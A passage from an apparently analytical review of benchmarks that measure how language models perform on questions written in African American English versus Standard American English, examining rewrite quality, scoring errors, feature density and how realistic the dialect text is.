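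| LogicBench, yes/no | −1.8 / 0.9 | 3.3 / 5.5 | 7.2 / 1.0 | – / 3.1 |

The table leaves out three models because of apparent copying errors. In the published paper, GPT-4o-mini has the mathematics and logic scores that Gupta and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B in their preprint, while Llama-3-8B has different scores. The model o1 has the same LogicBench scores as Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five dialects, in addition to the repeated row for FOLIO.

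With zero-shot prompting, DeepSeek-v3 scored 89.5% on GSM8K in SAE and 60.9% in AAE. Chain-of-thought prompting raised those scores to 90.3% and 84.1%. GPT-4o's results were similar. Both models could therefore solve most of the AAE problems when prompted to reason, as GPT-4o could on ReDial's planning task.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AAE score on SVAMP instead fell from 92.7% to 69.3% when the prompt asked it to reason. It scored 92.0% in AAE on ReDial's SVAMP questions with the same kind of prompt, so the drop is more likely due to a problem with extracting or marking its answers than to a sudden inability to do simple arithmetic.

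#### The reversal on MBPP

With chain-of-thought prompting, DeepSeek-v3 scored 74.3% on MBPP in SAE and 86.5% in AAE. GPT-4o and Claude also appear to have scored 10 to 11 points higher in AAE. This reversal comes mostly or entirely from a drop in the models' SAE scores, from 85.0–85.9% with zero-shot prompting to 73.8–74.3% with chain-of-thought prompting.

This reversal is poor evidence that models code better in AAE. Reasoning in writing might make a model worse at coding, for instance if the program that runs the code also picks up some of the explanation, but that should have affected the AAE questions too. Models from three companies are also unlikely to all lose 11 or 12 points on the SAE questions and end up within half a point of each other. The SAE scores on *EnDive*'s reading tasks were similarly close.

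The SAE scores on GSM8K have the same problem. Claude, DeepSeek-v3 and GPT-4o all score between 89.3% and 89.5% zero-shot on the SAE questions, while their AAE scores range from 57.3% to 74.5%.

#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro had gaps of 2 to 3 points on the logic tasks and almost none in mathematics or coding. Its average gap over the seven tasks was 1.1 points. At least one of the figures behind these results is unsound. *EnDive* has only 26 HumanEval problems in AAE and gives Gemini's score on them as 97.09%, but 25 correct answers would give 96.15% and 26 would give 100%.

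### The same model on both benchmarks

ReDial and *EnDive* drew questions from the same six sources, but AAE speakers rewrote them for ReDial and GPT-4o rewrote them for *EnDive*. Comparing one model on both shows which gaps survive a change of method. These are GPT-4o's scores without chain-of-thought prompting, with SAE accuracy first:

| Source | ReDial | Gap | EnDive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
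| HumanEval | 87.2 / 81.1 | 6.1 | 94.0 / 88.5 | 5.5 |
| MBPP | 70.0 / 70.7 | −0.7 | 85.0 / 84.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.3 / 94.7 | −1.3 | 89.3 / 57.3 | 32.0 |
| SVAMP | 93.3 / 91.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 / 90.8 | 3.3 |
| FOLIO | 93.8 / 87.0 | 6.8 | 73.5 / 64.9 | 8.6 |
| LogicBench | 72.0 / 68.5 | 3.5 | 82.7 / 79.1 (multiple choice), 75.8 / 72.6 (yes/no) | 3.6, 3.3 |

The gaps differ by less than 2 points on five of the six sources, all except GSM8K, even though the accuracy levels are sometimes far apart. On GSM8K, GPT-4o solved 94.7% of the problems that AAE speakers had rewritten but only 57.3% of *EnDive*'s versions. AAE itself cannot explain that difference, so the cause must be *EnDive*'s particular rewrites or how the researchers ran and marked the test.

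The agreement on the other sources is encouraging but may be partly due to luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gaps match less well. On FOLIO, it lost 1.9 points in ReDial and 12.7 in *EnDive*. On HumanEval, it scored 6.1 points higher with AAE in ReDial but 5.7 points lower in *EnDive*. The HumanEval comparison is very imprecise for both models because *EnDive* has only 26 AAE problems from that source.

### Short factual questions

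A much smaller study found no clear AAE gap on factual questions. In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions about history, sports, religion, politics and trivia from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They removed the passages, so the models had to answer from memory. An online tool translated the questions into AAE, and a speaker of the dialect reviewed the translations. Three people then marked the models' answers.

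| Model | Errors in SAE | Errors in AAE | Errors in West African Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Grok-2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

None of the differences between SAE and AAE was statistically significant. The increases for West African Pidgin were significant for GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2, so the test could detect a large effect. But for a model with an error rate of 45% in SAE, the gap had to be about 9 points to count as significant, so the test would usually miss a real gap of 3 points.

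The error rates were high in every variety, partly because some of the answers in SQuAD are out of date. A model that gives the current answer to such a question is marked wrong in both SAE and AAE, which leaves fewer questions where dialect can affect the score.

The AAE rewrites also changed little of the wording. In a question about threats to the Amazon rainforest, "what is one other factor that is pushing" became "what else pushin'", and almost nothing else changed. ReDial's writers often changed far more, including the instructions around the question.

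### The age of the evidence

The newest model in these four studies is again Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more than 20 months old as of December 2026. Its results come from the benchmark with the most doubtful data. ReDial has the most carefully written AAE questions, but the newest model tested on it is o1-preview, from September 2024. Most of the other models are older or much weaker.

These figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models. The small gaps for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that models trained to reason at length lose less accuracy in AAE, and many newer models are trained this way. But o1 still lost 9.5 points on LogicBench, so its gap on logic questions is larger than its overall gap.

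Lin and colleagues have published ReDial's questions, so testing a current model on them would take little effort. The results would be hard to interpret if the model's training data included the questions and answers. Much of the benchmark is also too easy, because o1 already scored above 90% in AAE on GSM8K, SVAMP, FOLIO and AsyncHow. Those scores leave little room for a better model to score higher.

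## Does the rewriting itself make the questions harder?

Some rewritten questions are harder than the originals, and a few no longer have the same correct answer. In the more careful studies, these faults seem too rare to explain most of the dialect gap. Faulty rewrites or scoring errors probably explain much of the largest gaps in AAVENUE and *EnDive*.

Rewriting a question in African American English can make it harder in two ways. The rewrite can introduce a flaw that would leave even a perfect reader unsure of the official answer, or it can preserve the answer but make it harder to find. Flawed questions are easier to count, and most available checks detect only those.

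### How a rewrite can change a question

A rewrite can make a question harder by leaving out information. In ReDial's coding tasks, the SAE instructions tell the model to make sure the function "is named as python_function", but one AAE version has only "you gon' write a python function, python_function". Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o took this as a general statement and not as an instruction about the name. They attribute the error to AAE grammar, but "you are going to write a Python function, python_function" is just as vague in SAE. Researchers can test for this by putting a rewrite back into SAE word for word, since dialect did not cause any difficulty that remains.

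A ReDial mathematics problem is also confusing for a reason other than dialect. In the AAE version, a man sells "4 fewer boxes of apple pie" on Saturday than on Sunday, and "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday. If "15 more" means 15 more than on Saturday, the problem contradicts itself, because the difference between the two days cannot be both 4 and 15. The intended meaning seems to be that he sold 15 boxes on Sunday and therefore 11 on Saturday. GPT-4o got stuck on the contradiction, and Lin and colleagues cite this as a sign that dialect limits its reasoning. But "15 more boxes" is equally confusing in SAE. Either the rewriter added "more", or the original problem already had the flaw.

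Fillers can also make a number sound approximate. For *EnDive*, GPT-4o translated a problem into Chicano English as "Joy can read like 8 pages of a book in 20 minutes". Since "like" can mean "about", Joy might need about five hours to read 120 pages instead of exactly five. Most people would ignore the word in a mathematics problem, but the original wording doesn't have this ambiguity.

Rewriting can change a problem's units. In another *EnDive* problem, Peter has $2, buys soda at $0.25 an ounce and leaves with $0.50. In the Indian English version, he has 2 rupees, the soda costs 25 paise an ounce and he leaves with 50 paise. The answer is still 6 ounces, but the solver has to know that a rupee is 100 paise. If the question had asked how much Peter spent, the answer could have changed from 1.50 to 150, and a marking program expecting 1.50 would reject the correct reply.

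Rewriting can break the links between statements in logic questions, which often depend on a repeated word. In one *EnDive* item, the premises are that if a movie is popular, some people enjoy watching it, and that things people enjoy get attention. It follows that popular movies get attention. GPT-4o's AAE version has "some folks like watchin' it" in one premise and "All things that some folks enjoy" in the other. "Like" and "enjoy" are close in meaning, but strict logic does not allow the step from one to the other. A translator working sentence by sentence can easily make such a change because each sentence still reads well on its own.

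Rewriting a problem in AAE can change its correct answer. In one ReDial problem, the premises are that some bears live in zoos and that zoo bears are not wild. The model must decide whether it is necessarily true that not all bears are wild. In the SAE version, it is. The AAE version changes "are not wild" to "ain't considered wild", so that premise describes only how people regard zoo bears, and the instructions forbid outside knowledge. The strictly correct answer is now "neither", but the answer key still has "necessarily true".

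One of ReDial's AAE prompts has "tehn" for "then", and another runs sentences together without a space. These are typing errors, not features of AAE, and Lin and colleagues found in a separate test that typing errors alone lower accuracy.

Rewriting can also make a question easier, as it probably did when an AAE speaker explained why a coding example returns "False". In the average, errors like this can cancel out errors that make questions harder, so a small gap does not prove that the rewrites were faithful.

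### Tasks that resist rewriting

Some tasks are no longer valid when translated into another dialect. CoLA, one of the tasks in GLUE, asks whether a sentence is grammatical. "He nice" is ungrammatical in SAE but grammatical in AAE, so translation can make an ungrammatical sentence grammatical while the answer key stays the same. Ziems and colleagues made no gold set for CoLA.

WSC is fragile for a different reason. Each question asks whether one particular pronoun refers to one particular noun, so the rewriter must keep both and add no competitors. AAE speakers often follow a subject with a pronoun, and GPT-4o imitates this. It did so in "All social media apps with chat features, they software". An invented WSC item shows what can go wrong:

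| Version | Text | Who is "she"? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Dana thanked Ruth for the help she had given. | Ruth |
| AAE | Dana, she thanked Ruth for the help she done gave. | Dana, then Ruth |

A rewritten sentence can keep the original meaning but add a second "she". The question "Does 'she' refer to Ruth?" then has one answer for the first "she" and another for the second. The rewriter might also replace the pronoun with a name, or change "the city councilmen" to "them city folks", so that the question refers to words that are no longer in the text.

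The results on *EnDive* are consistent with this kind of damage. Without chain-of-thought prompting, DeepSeek-v3 scored between 54.2% and 55.0% on WSC in AAE, Chicano English, Jamaican English and Singaporean English, only a little better than guessing. These varieties have quite different grammars, so a model that only had trouble with some of their features would probably not do almost equally badly in all four.

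Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 72.1% of the AAE items right, so the rewriting can't have broken all of them. But it could still have broken many, because a guess on a yes/no question is right half the time. A model that answered every intact question correctly and guessed on the rest would score 72.1% if 56% of the items were broken.

### The same task in different studies

#### MultiRC and WSC

As the reading results showed, GPT-4o's large gap is on MultiRC in AAVENUE but on WSC in *EnDive*.

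The rewrites are a likely cause of the gap on MultiRC, because the task depends on scattered details and AAVENUE's translations kept very little of the original wording. Gupta and colleagues give separate quality scores for the AAE paragraphs and questions but none for the answer options, which suggests that the options stayed in SAE. If so, a model had to match an AAE paragraph to answers written for the SAE one.

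The five models in AAVENUE also scored almost the same on MultiRC in AAE, between 70.7% and 73.7%. One would expect such similar scores if all five failed on the same broken questions. Gupta and colleagues could test this by checking whether the models got the same questions wrong. If all five shared most of the errors that occurred only in AAE, a person should inspect those questions before anyone attributes the errors to the models.

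The comparison shows that the large gaps are not stable properties of the models, but it cannot show how much of each gap came from faulty rewriting. The two studies may have used different samples, prompts and versions of GPT-4o, and the SAE scores in *EnDive* are doubtful.

#### GSM8K in five varieties of English

*EnDive* reports a second large gap, on GSM8K's mathematics problems, and the benchmark's other dialects help to explain it. The table shows how many points each model lost compared with SAE, first zero-shot and then with chain-of-thought prompting. The figures come from the preprint by Gupta and colleagues because the published version appears to contain copying errors.

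| Variety | DeepSeek-v3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 28.7 / 6.2 | 32.0 / 4.5 | 53.4 / −0.4 | 15.0 / 23.9 |
| Chicano English | 29.7 / 12.9 | 31.6 / 13.6 | 53.4 / −0.1 | 36.4 / 23.9 |
| Indian English | 29.1 / 3.2 | 38.4 / 2.6 | 55.6 / −2.5 | 6.5 / 23.6 |
| Jamaican English | 29.2 / 9.4 | 34.2 / 6.0 | 56.2 / 0.1 | 21.5 / 24.0 |
| Singaporean English | 38.1 / 11.8 | 30.8 / 7.5 | 54.7 / −1.2 | 48.6 / 25.7 |

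GPT-4o-mini lost between 53 and 56 points in every variety, and the loss disappeared when the prompt asked it to reason. Such similar losses are suspicious because the rewrites differ so much. GPT-4o's Indian English was often so close to SAE that the similarity filter discarded 56.5% of the problems, compared with 0.1% in Jamaican English. If the model's difficulty were really with dialect, the loss should have been much smaller in Indian English.

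Broken questions cannot explain the zero-shot losses either. GPT-4o-mini solved 90.0% of the AAE problems when it reasoned, so at least that many contained the facts needed to solve them. A fault in the format or the scoring is more likely. For example, the model may have worked through the SAE problems step by step but given only a number for the AAE problems. GSM8K problems take several steps, and a small model that answers immediately will get many of them wrong in any dialect.

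Claude shows the opposite pattern. Its zero-shot losses range from 6.5 to 48.6 points, but with chain-of-thought prompting it lost 24 to 26 points in every variety. Again, the near-identical losses suggest that the researchers' program failed to read or mark a fixed share of the answers. DeepSeek-v3 and GPT-4o have more plausible results with chain-of-thought prompting. Their losses are smallest in Indian English, the variety for which GPT-4o changed the questions least.

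#### The effect of the similarity filter

*EnDive*'s similarity filter makes all these comparisons harder to interpret, because it keeps the most altered questions. Some of those contain more dialect features, and others are loose paraphrases that are more likely to have lost a fact. The discarded questions include those that differ from the original only by a verb ending or a dropped "is". If a model had answered one of those differently, that would have been the clearest evidence of a problem with AAE.

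The possible effect on the gap is easy to estimate. Suppose the discarded questions would have shown no gap at all. The gap on the full set would then be the published gap multiplied by the share of questions that remained:

| Task and model (zero-shot) | Share kept | Published gap | Gap on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC, DeepSeek-v3 | 88.2% | 26.9 | 23.7 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-v3 | 83.6% | 28.7 | 24.0 |
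| HumanEval, GPT-4o | 15.9% | 5.5 | 0.9 |

Under this assumption, the filter accounts for only a few points of the large gaps on WSC and GSM8K. It matters most for coding, where the published result covers a small and unusual part of the benchmark. The filter also leaves a different set of questions for each dialect, so comparing AAE with Indian English partly means comparing different problems.

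### How many questions could be broken?

#### Round-trip translation

Zhou and colleagues found no difference in meaning in 93.7% of the exam questions that they translated into AAE and back. This puts a limit on how much of the gap could come from changed questions. If d is the share of questions whose meaning changed, then:

gap = d × (gap on changed questions) + (1 − d) × (gap on unchanged questions)

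In the worst case, the model gets every changed question right in SAE and wrong in AAE, a gap of 100 points on those questions. With d = 0.063, they contribute 6.3 points to the overall gap.

The real contribution of the changed questions is probably smaller. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.5% in SAE and 71.8% in AAE on exam questions with the standard prompt, a gap of 10.7 points. If the model could only guess among four options on the changed questions, its accuracy on them would fall from about 82.5% to 25%. Since 6.3% of the questions were changed, this would account for 0.063 × 57.5, or 3.6 points, of the gap.

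Even the worst-case figure, 6.3 points, is smaller than 18 of the 21 exam gaps that Zhou and colleagues found across seven models and three groups of subjects. The exceptions are Mistral's gaps in the sciences and the humanities and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap in the sciences.

This argument assumes that the 100 checked questions were representative. With a sample that small, the true share of changed questions could reasonably be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. At 13%, changed questions could, in the worst case, account for all but three of the 21 gaps. The changes may also cluster in certain subjects. A question in law or sociology often depends on the exact meaning of a phrase, while a physics question may consist mostly of numbers and symbols. The gaps were largest in the social sciences and humanities, which is what we would expect if rewriting had damaged those questions more.

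Another result from the same study suggests that much of the loss was recoverable. When Zhou and colleagues combined several instructions in a longer prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the AAE questions rose from 71.8% to 78.8%, while its SAE accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Since better instructions cannot restore meaning that a question lost in the rewriting, many of the AAE questions the model had previously got wrong must still have been answerable.

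#### Scores of the strongest model

The strongest model's score also limits how many questions the rewriting is likely to have made unanswerable, since a question that any model reliably gets right in AAE is probably still answerable. This check works best when a model is unlikely to guess the right answer, as in ReDial's planning task, where the answer is an exact length of time.

On that task, GPT-4o answered 113 fewer questions correctly in AAE than in SAE. But o1 answered 222 of the same 240 AAE questions correctly, so the rewriting can have made at most about 18 unanswerable. Even if GPT-4o got all 18 right in SAE and wrong in AAE, it would still have a net loss of 95 on the questions o1 answered correctly.

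Rewriting can make a question harder even if it remains solvable. In SAE, the planning problems have statements such as "Step 1 must precede step 2". The AAE version of the fishing problem leaves out the word "step" and refers only to "1" and "the 2". A reader can work out what the numbers mean, but has to do so six times while also tracking the order. This may be easy for a model that reasons at length but not for GPT-4o without chain-of-thought prompting.

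#### Average ratings

Ratings of faithfulness are less useful for setting a limit. The AAE translations in *EnDive* averaged 6.28 out of 7, but they would have the same average if 88% were rated 7 and the other 12% were rated 1. For a benchmark, the number of badly wrong translations matters more than the average, and Gupta and colleagues do not report that number.

### Starting from real AAE

Most benchmarks translate SAE questions into AAE. If the translation instead starts from AAE text that a person wrote, only the SAE version can contain translation errors. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* took this approach to build REAL-AAE, a collection of tweets in three versions.

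#### The construction of REAL-AAE

The tweets come from TwitterAAE, whose creators used location and demographic data to identify accounts likely to belong to African Americans. The researchers kept 17,495 tweets with at least ten words and removed links, usernames and unusual characters. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, translated them into SAE and back. The researchers discarded only 16 tweets. Gemini's safety filter blocked ten, five translations came with added explanations, and one translation was empty.

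Three AAE speakers on the research team rated 2,000 of the SAE translations as having the same meaning as the original tweet, partly the same meaning or a changed meaning. The study reports 91.3% "semantic agreement", which means that all three speakers chose the same option for 91.3% of the tweets, even if that option was "meaning changed". The study does not report the share of translations that they considered equivalent.

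In an automatic check, a small sentiment classifier gave the AAE and SAE versions of 81.4% of the tweets the same label. Among the rest, the SAE version received the more positive label 2,154 times and the more negative label 1,091 times. The classifier may rate AAE as more negative than it is, or Gemini may have softened the tweets when rewriting them. In one published example, Gemini replaced a thinly disguised swear word, used three times, with "nonsense".

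The translations also standardize spelling and capitalization. One tweet has "Fone", "Upp" and a capital letter at the start of almost every word, all of which disappear in the SAE version. Differences between the two versions therefore reflect the writer's typing habits as well as AAE.

#### Conditional Dialect Group Invariance

The simplest measure in the study's sentiment test is Dialect Group Invariance (DGI), the share of tweets that a model labels the same way in AAE and SAE. If the labels differ, either the model reacted to the dialect or the translation changed the meaning.

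The researchers designed conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI) to separate these causes:

cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label, given that AAE label = back-translated AAE label)

They calculated it only for tweets whose back-translation most of the AAE speakers found natural, because an error in the SAE version should carry over into the back-translation. Suppose a model labels the original tweet negative, the SAE version neutral and the back-translation negative. The back-translation has the same content as the SAE version but is in AAE, so the dialect is the more likely reason for the change.

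The table shows the results and an estimate of how often a model gave the original tweet and its back-translation the same label. The estimate is the share of tweets with the same label in all three versions, divided by cDGI without the naturalness condition. For Gemma-3, this is 84.4% / 88.9%, or 95%. The estimate assumes that both figures describe similar sets of tweets.

| Model | Same label in AAE and SAE (DGI) | Same label in both AAE versions (estimate) | cDGI, with 95% confidence interval |
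|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.9% | 95% | 86.6% ± 3.2 |
| Phi-4 | 81.4% | 94% | 82.7% ± 3.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79.5% | 91% | 81.5% ± 3.0 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 78.0% | 97% | 79.2% ± 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49.1% | 46% | 58.3% ± 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.8% | 50% | 52.5% ± 3.1 |

cDGI is only 1 to 9 points higher than DGI, so 82% to 95% of the disagreement between AAE and SAE remains after the filtering. The researchers conclude that translation errors explain only a small part of it. The ranking of the models also stayed the same when they required all three speakers to find a back-translation natural, or dropped that condition.

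The conclusion is reasonable for the four models at the top of the table. They gave two AAE versions of a tweet the same label more than 90% of the time, but gave the AAE and SAE versions the same label only 78% to 85% of the time. The extra disagreement appears when the text changes to SAE, not whenever Gemini rewords it.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B changed their labels about as often between two AAE versions as between AAE and SAE. Their low scores therefore seem to reflect a general sensitivity to rewording, with little sign of an effect specific to dialect. The study does not include SAE paraphrases, which would make this clearer for all six models.

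cDGI can also miss some translation errors. If Gemini softens a swear word in SAE and puts a strong word back when it returns to AAE, the original and the back-translation will match even though the SAE version is milder. The measure would count the resulting change of label as an effect of dialect.

These results support the view that models react to AAE itself, but changes in sentiment labels are weak evidence about accuracy on benchmarks.

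### Gaps on questions rewritten by AAE speakers

Gaps also appear when people rewrite the questions, which is the best reply to the claim that faulty translation causes the gaps. In ReDial, AAE speakers rewrote the questions and other people checked them, and every model still scored lower in AAE. Writers also had instructions to leave any part unchanged if they were unsure about it.

This reply is strong but incomplete. The problems about bears and apple pies passed every check, and Lin and colleagues do not report how many questions the checkers sent back. The results from the 13 models are also not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same rewrites and a flawed question could lower every score.

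It is somewhat reassuring that broken questions could explain the whole of ReDial's average gap of 6.8 points only if there were many of them. At least 83 of the 1,216 rewrites (6.8%) would have to be unusable, even if every model had answered the original SAE versions of those questions correctly. The models averaged only 59.7% in SAE. If they scored the same on the originals of the broken questions, about 139 rewrites (11%) would have to be unusable. A random sample of 100 pairs would then contain about 11 broken questions, which should be easy to find by reading the sample.

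It is more difficult to rule out that the rewriting made the questions harder without breaking them. When Lin and colleagues used Multi-VALUE's rules to add AAE grammar to the SAE questions, accuracy generally fell much less than it did on the speakers' versions. They conclude that rules miss important parts of real AAE. But the speakers also added fillers, replaced plain instructions with idioms and rearranged sentences. Similar changes might make a question harder in SAE too.

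### How would AAE speakers score on both versions?

AAE speakers wrote, compared or rated texts for AAVENUE, *EnDive*, ReDial and the exam questions of Zhou and colleagues, but they did not take the tests. None of these projects therefore has scores from AAE speakers on both versions.

Such a test would be simple to design. Each person would answer half the questions in AAE and the other half in SAE, and another person would do the reverse, so every question would get answers in both versions without anyone seeing it twice. With 300 questions, five answers to each version and an average score of about 80%, the researchers could estimate the gap between the speakers' scores on the two versions to within roughly 3 points.

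If the speakers did equally well in both varieties while a model lost 7 points, the rewriting would be unlikely to explain the model's loss. If they lost 5 points as well, most of the model's gap might reflect harder questions. But the speakers might also lose points because the text is unfamiliar, even if its meaning is clear, since most AAE speakers learned to read in SAE and rarely see exam questions in AAE. Recording how long people took and asking which sentences they had to reread would help separate these causes.

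Educational testing has a similar problem when an exam is given in two languages. A question shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly because they belong to different groups or took different versions of the test. Specialists check each question separately, since a test can be fair on average and still contain several bad questions. The same approach would suit a dialect benchmark. A question that nearly all speakers get right in SAE and wrong in AAE needs a new translation, regardless of the average gap.

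A smaller check would need only one speaker per question. The speaker would answer the AAE version without seeing the original, and the researchers would compare the answer with the key. This could catch errors that a naturalness rating misses. For example, a careful reader who answered "neither" to the problem about bears would have exposed the error in it. The check would not measure small differences in difficulty.

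## Do the rewritten questions resemble how speakers write?

A rewritten question can keep its meaning and still be something nobody would write. For example, the invented Wikipedia-style sentence "The treaty ended the war, and Britain no longer had any claim to the colonies" could become, in AAE, "The treaty done ended the war, and Britain ain't have no claim to the colonies no more." The rewrite is grammatical and states the same facts, but few people would expect to find it in an encyclopedia. A model that misreads it has trouble with AAE grammar, but the error doesn't show how often the model would fail a real user.

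### Variation between speakers and settings

AAE speakers don't use every feature at every opportunity. *African American English speaking 2nd graders, verbal–s, and educational achievement* points out that "She is making coffee" and "She making coffee" are both AAE, so a speaker who keeps the "is" has not switched to SAE. Ziems and colleagues note that the density of features varies with region, age and gender, and with how people present themselves in a given setting. The speakers in their study all came from Atlanta, and some disliked spellings that the researchers had taken from the linguistics literature.

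Those descriptions also come mostly from speech, and children who speak AAE tend to use fewer of its features when they write, according to *Language Variation in the Writing of African American Students*. The features they use less include "ain't", negative concord and habitual "be", all heavily stigmatized. The writing studied was schoolwork, though, and messages to friends follow other norms.

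Many speakers switch between AAE and SAE to suit the situation, which linguists call code-switching. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* surveyed 104 Black Americans about which variety a chatbot or autocomplete tool should use in various settings. Most preferred either SAE or an option to choose for themselves. They leaned towards SAE for completing emails, but were more open to a tool that matched their own variety in text messages.

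Real AAE is often close to SAE. Deas and colleagues scored the word overlap between their AAE texts and the SAE versions, with 100 meaning complete overlap. The average was 84 for interview excerpts and 66 for tweets, even though they had favoured texts with many AAE-like patterns. *EnDive* discarded rewrites that stayed close to the original, which may have removed some of its most realistic questions.

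Translations also tend to lose features of informal writing. One text in the same collection reads, "Since RED gone, my HEAD gone & dats thee ONLY shit WRK." GPT-4 translated an SAE version of it into AAE as "Since Red gone, my head gone, and that's the only thing workin'." The translation drops "is" in the right places but loses the capitals, the ampersand and most of the unusual spellings.

### Density and setting in VALUE

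Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that the density of features in VALUE "may appear exaggerated". The exaggeration was deliberate, because they wanted to stress-test models.

The mix of features is unusual too. In QNLI, which uses Wikipedia text, the program dropped an auxiliary in 42% of items and added negative concord in 1%. In recorded interviews with AAE speakers, Dunlap and McCoy detected a dropped "is" or "are" in about 3.5% of sentences and negative concord in 5.1%. The comparison is rough because VALUE's rule also covers other auxiliaries. The source text probably explains much of the difference. Encyclopedia articles have many sentences that state what something is and few negative ones, and a rewrite keeps that pattern even if every change is grammatical.

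The speakers in Atlanta judged social acceptability separately from grammar, on a scale where 5 out of 10 meant "a bit sensitive" and 7 meant "passing". The approval rates of more than 90% for VALUE's rules cover only grammar, so they don't show that speakers would expect to see these sentences in a news article.

People are more likely to use AAE for some benchmark tasks than for others. They might well describe a money problem or post a film review in AAE. With BoolQ, a user might type an AAE question about a Wikipedia article, but the article would be in SAE. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* matches that situation by rewriting only the questions, whereas AAVENUE rewrites the passages too. A programmer might ask for a function in AAE but seems less likely to write a detailed specification with many AAE features. Students who want help with an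 exam question would probably paste it in unchanged.

### AAE written by language models

Dunlap and McCoy compared AAE from three models with AAE from people. Each model wrote 1,000 interview-style life stories and thousands of tweets. The human texts were 272 interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) and about 111,000 tweets from TwitterAAE. A program counted seven grammatical features. The table gives the rates of five of them per 10,000 sentences for people and two of the models.

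| Feature | Interviews: people | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Tweets: people | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped "is" or "are" | 355 | 291 | 633 | 255 | 254 | 255 |
| Negative concord | 515 | 231 | 23 | 250 | 267 | 205 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 159 | under 1 | 242 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 14 | 11 | 44 | 4 | 88 |
| Completive "done" | 11 | 2 | under 1 | 14 | 66 | 3 |

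In the interviews, all three models used negative concord, habitual "be" and "done" less often than people did, but Gemma-2-27B used "ain't" three times as often. The pattern was less clear in the tweets. Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did, while GPT-4o-mini used "ain't" half as often and habitual "be" twice as often.

The results for tweets are probably the better guide to model-written benchmarks, because the published prompt for tweets names AAE, as a translation prompt does. The interview prompt has the model play an African American person from a particular city and never mentions AAE, which may be why GPT-4o-mini almost never wrote "ain't" in the interviews. GPT-4o-mini also translated AAVENUE's questions. If it used the same features at similar rates when translating, those questions contain habitual "be" more often than ordinary writing does, and "ain't"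 less often.

Some of the counts are uncertain. The program was 96% accurate at detecting a dropped "is" or "are" on about 500 hand-labelled sentences, but its 4% error rate is higher than the 3.5% of interview sentences in which it reported the feature. The subjects it most often identified for a dropped verb include "him" and "me", so it may have wrongly counted sentences such as "I saw him running". The results for "ain't" are more reliable because the program made no errors on that word. But a check that supposedly used interview samples gives a rate for "ain't" that matches the rate in the tweets, so one of the tables may be mislabelled.

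Dunlap and McCoy also read ten interviews generated by each model and found recurring stereotypes. The invented speakers often grew up poor, with a single parent and violence nearby, and some escaped through basketball or the army. Others expressed pride in Black history or mentored young people. The topics of the tweets were mostly unproblematic. The risk of stereotypes is greater when a model invents new AAE questions than when it translates existing ones, because an existing question fixes the facts.

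The low counts in the interviews seem to conflict with *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, in which Black American judges saw more AAE features in the models' text than in speakers' own words. The judges may have been reacting to spelling and stock phrases, which Dunlap and McCoy's program didn't count. One continuation by Mixtral includes "tuh", "mah" and "ya feel me", and a judge strongly agreed that it sounded like mockery. The models in that study were also given several real examples.

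The same judges rated real AAE tweets. On the scale from −2 to 2, the tweets averaged −0.57 for containing AAE features and −0.30 for sounding like something a Black American would say. GPT-4o-mini's continuations scored 0.99 and 0.79. The imitation outscored real writing, which suggests that such ratings, perhaps including AAVENUE's, measure how well a text fits people's expectations of AAE.

### Recorded conversations

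De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 excerpts of unscripted speech, each five turns long, from CORAAL. They used only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, since people may shift towards SAE with strangers. A linguist marked five features: habitual "be", a dropped "is" or "are", a missing -s on verbs ("when he come down here"), "is" or "was" with a plural subject, and negative concord.

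Of the 100 excerpts, 37 had none of these features and only 22 had more than one. The counts for each feature add up to 106, so at least 394 of the 500 turns had none. AAE has many other features, but a benchmark with several of these five in every sentence has them much more often than relaxed conversation does.

The researchers then asked models to find the features. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. F1 combines the two and has a maximum of 1. The last column gives the score when models wrote their own instructions after a warning about false alarms.

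| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Classifier trained on CORAAL | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | – |

Without reasoning, the models found nearly every real case, but about half of their detections were wrong. A developer who used one of them to check rewritten questions for AAE features would accept too many questions that lack them. Gemini with reasoning would be a much better checker, at least for these five features.

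In a second test, the models wrote the next turn of each conversation 50 times. They were given a one-line summary of what the speaker should say, and the prompt didn't mention dialect. The classifier found at least one of the five features in 5.0% of turns by Gemini with reasoning, 7.1% by Gemini without reasoning, and 7.5% by GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 14% of the speakers' real next turns. There were only 100 real turns, so the true rate for speakers could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%.

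Models therefore seem to use less AAE than people do unless they are asked for it, but asking can push some features well above human rates. The density of AAE features in a model-written benchmark may depend more on the prompt than on how people talk. One limitation is that a single linguist did all the marking, and no AAE speakers were available to check it.

### How do AAE speakers write to chatbots?

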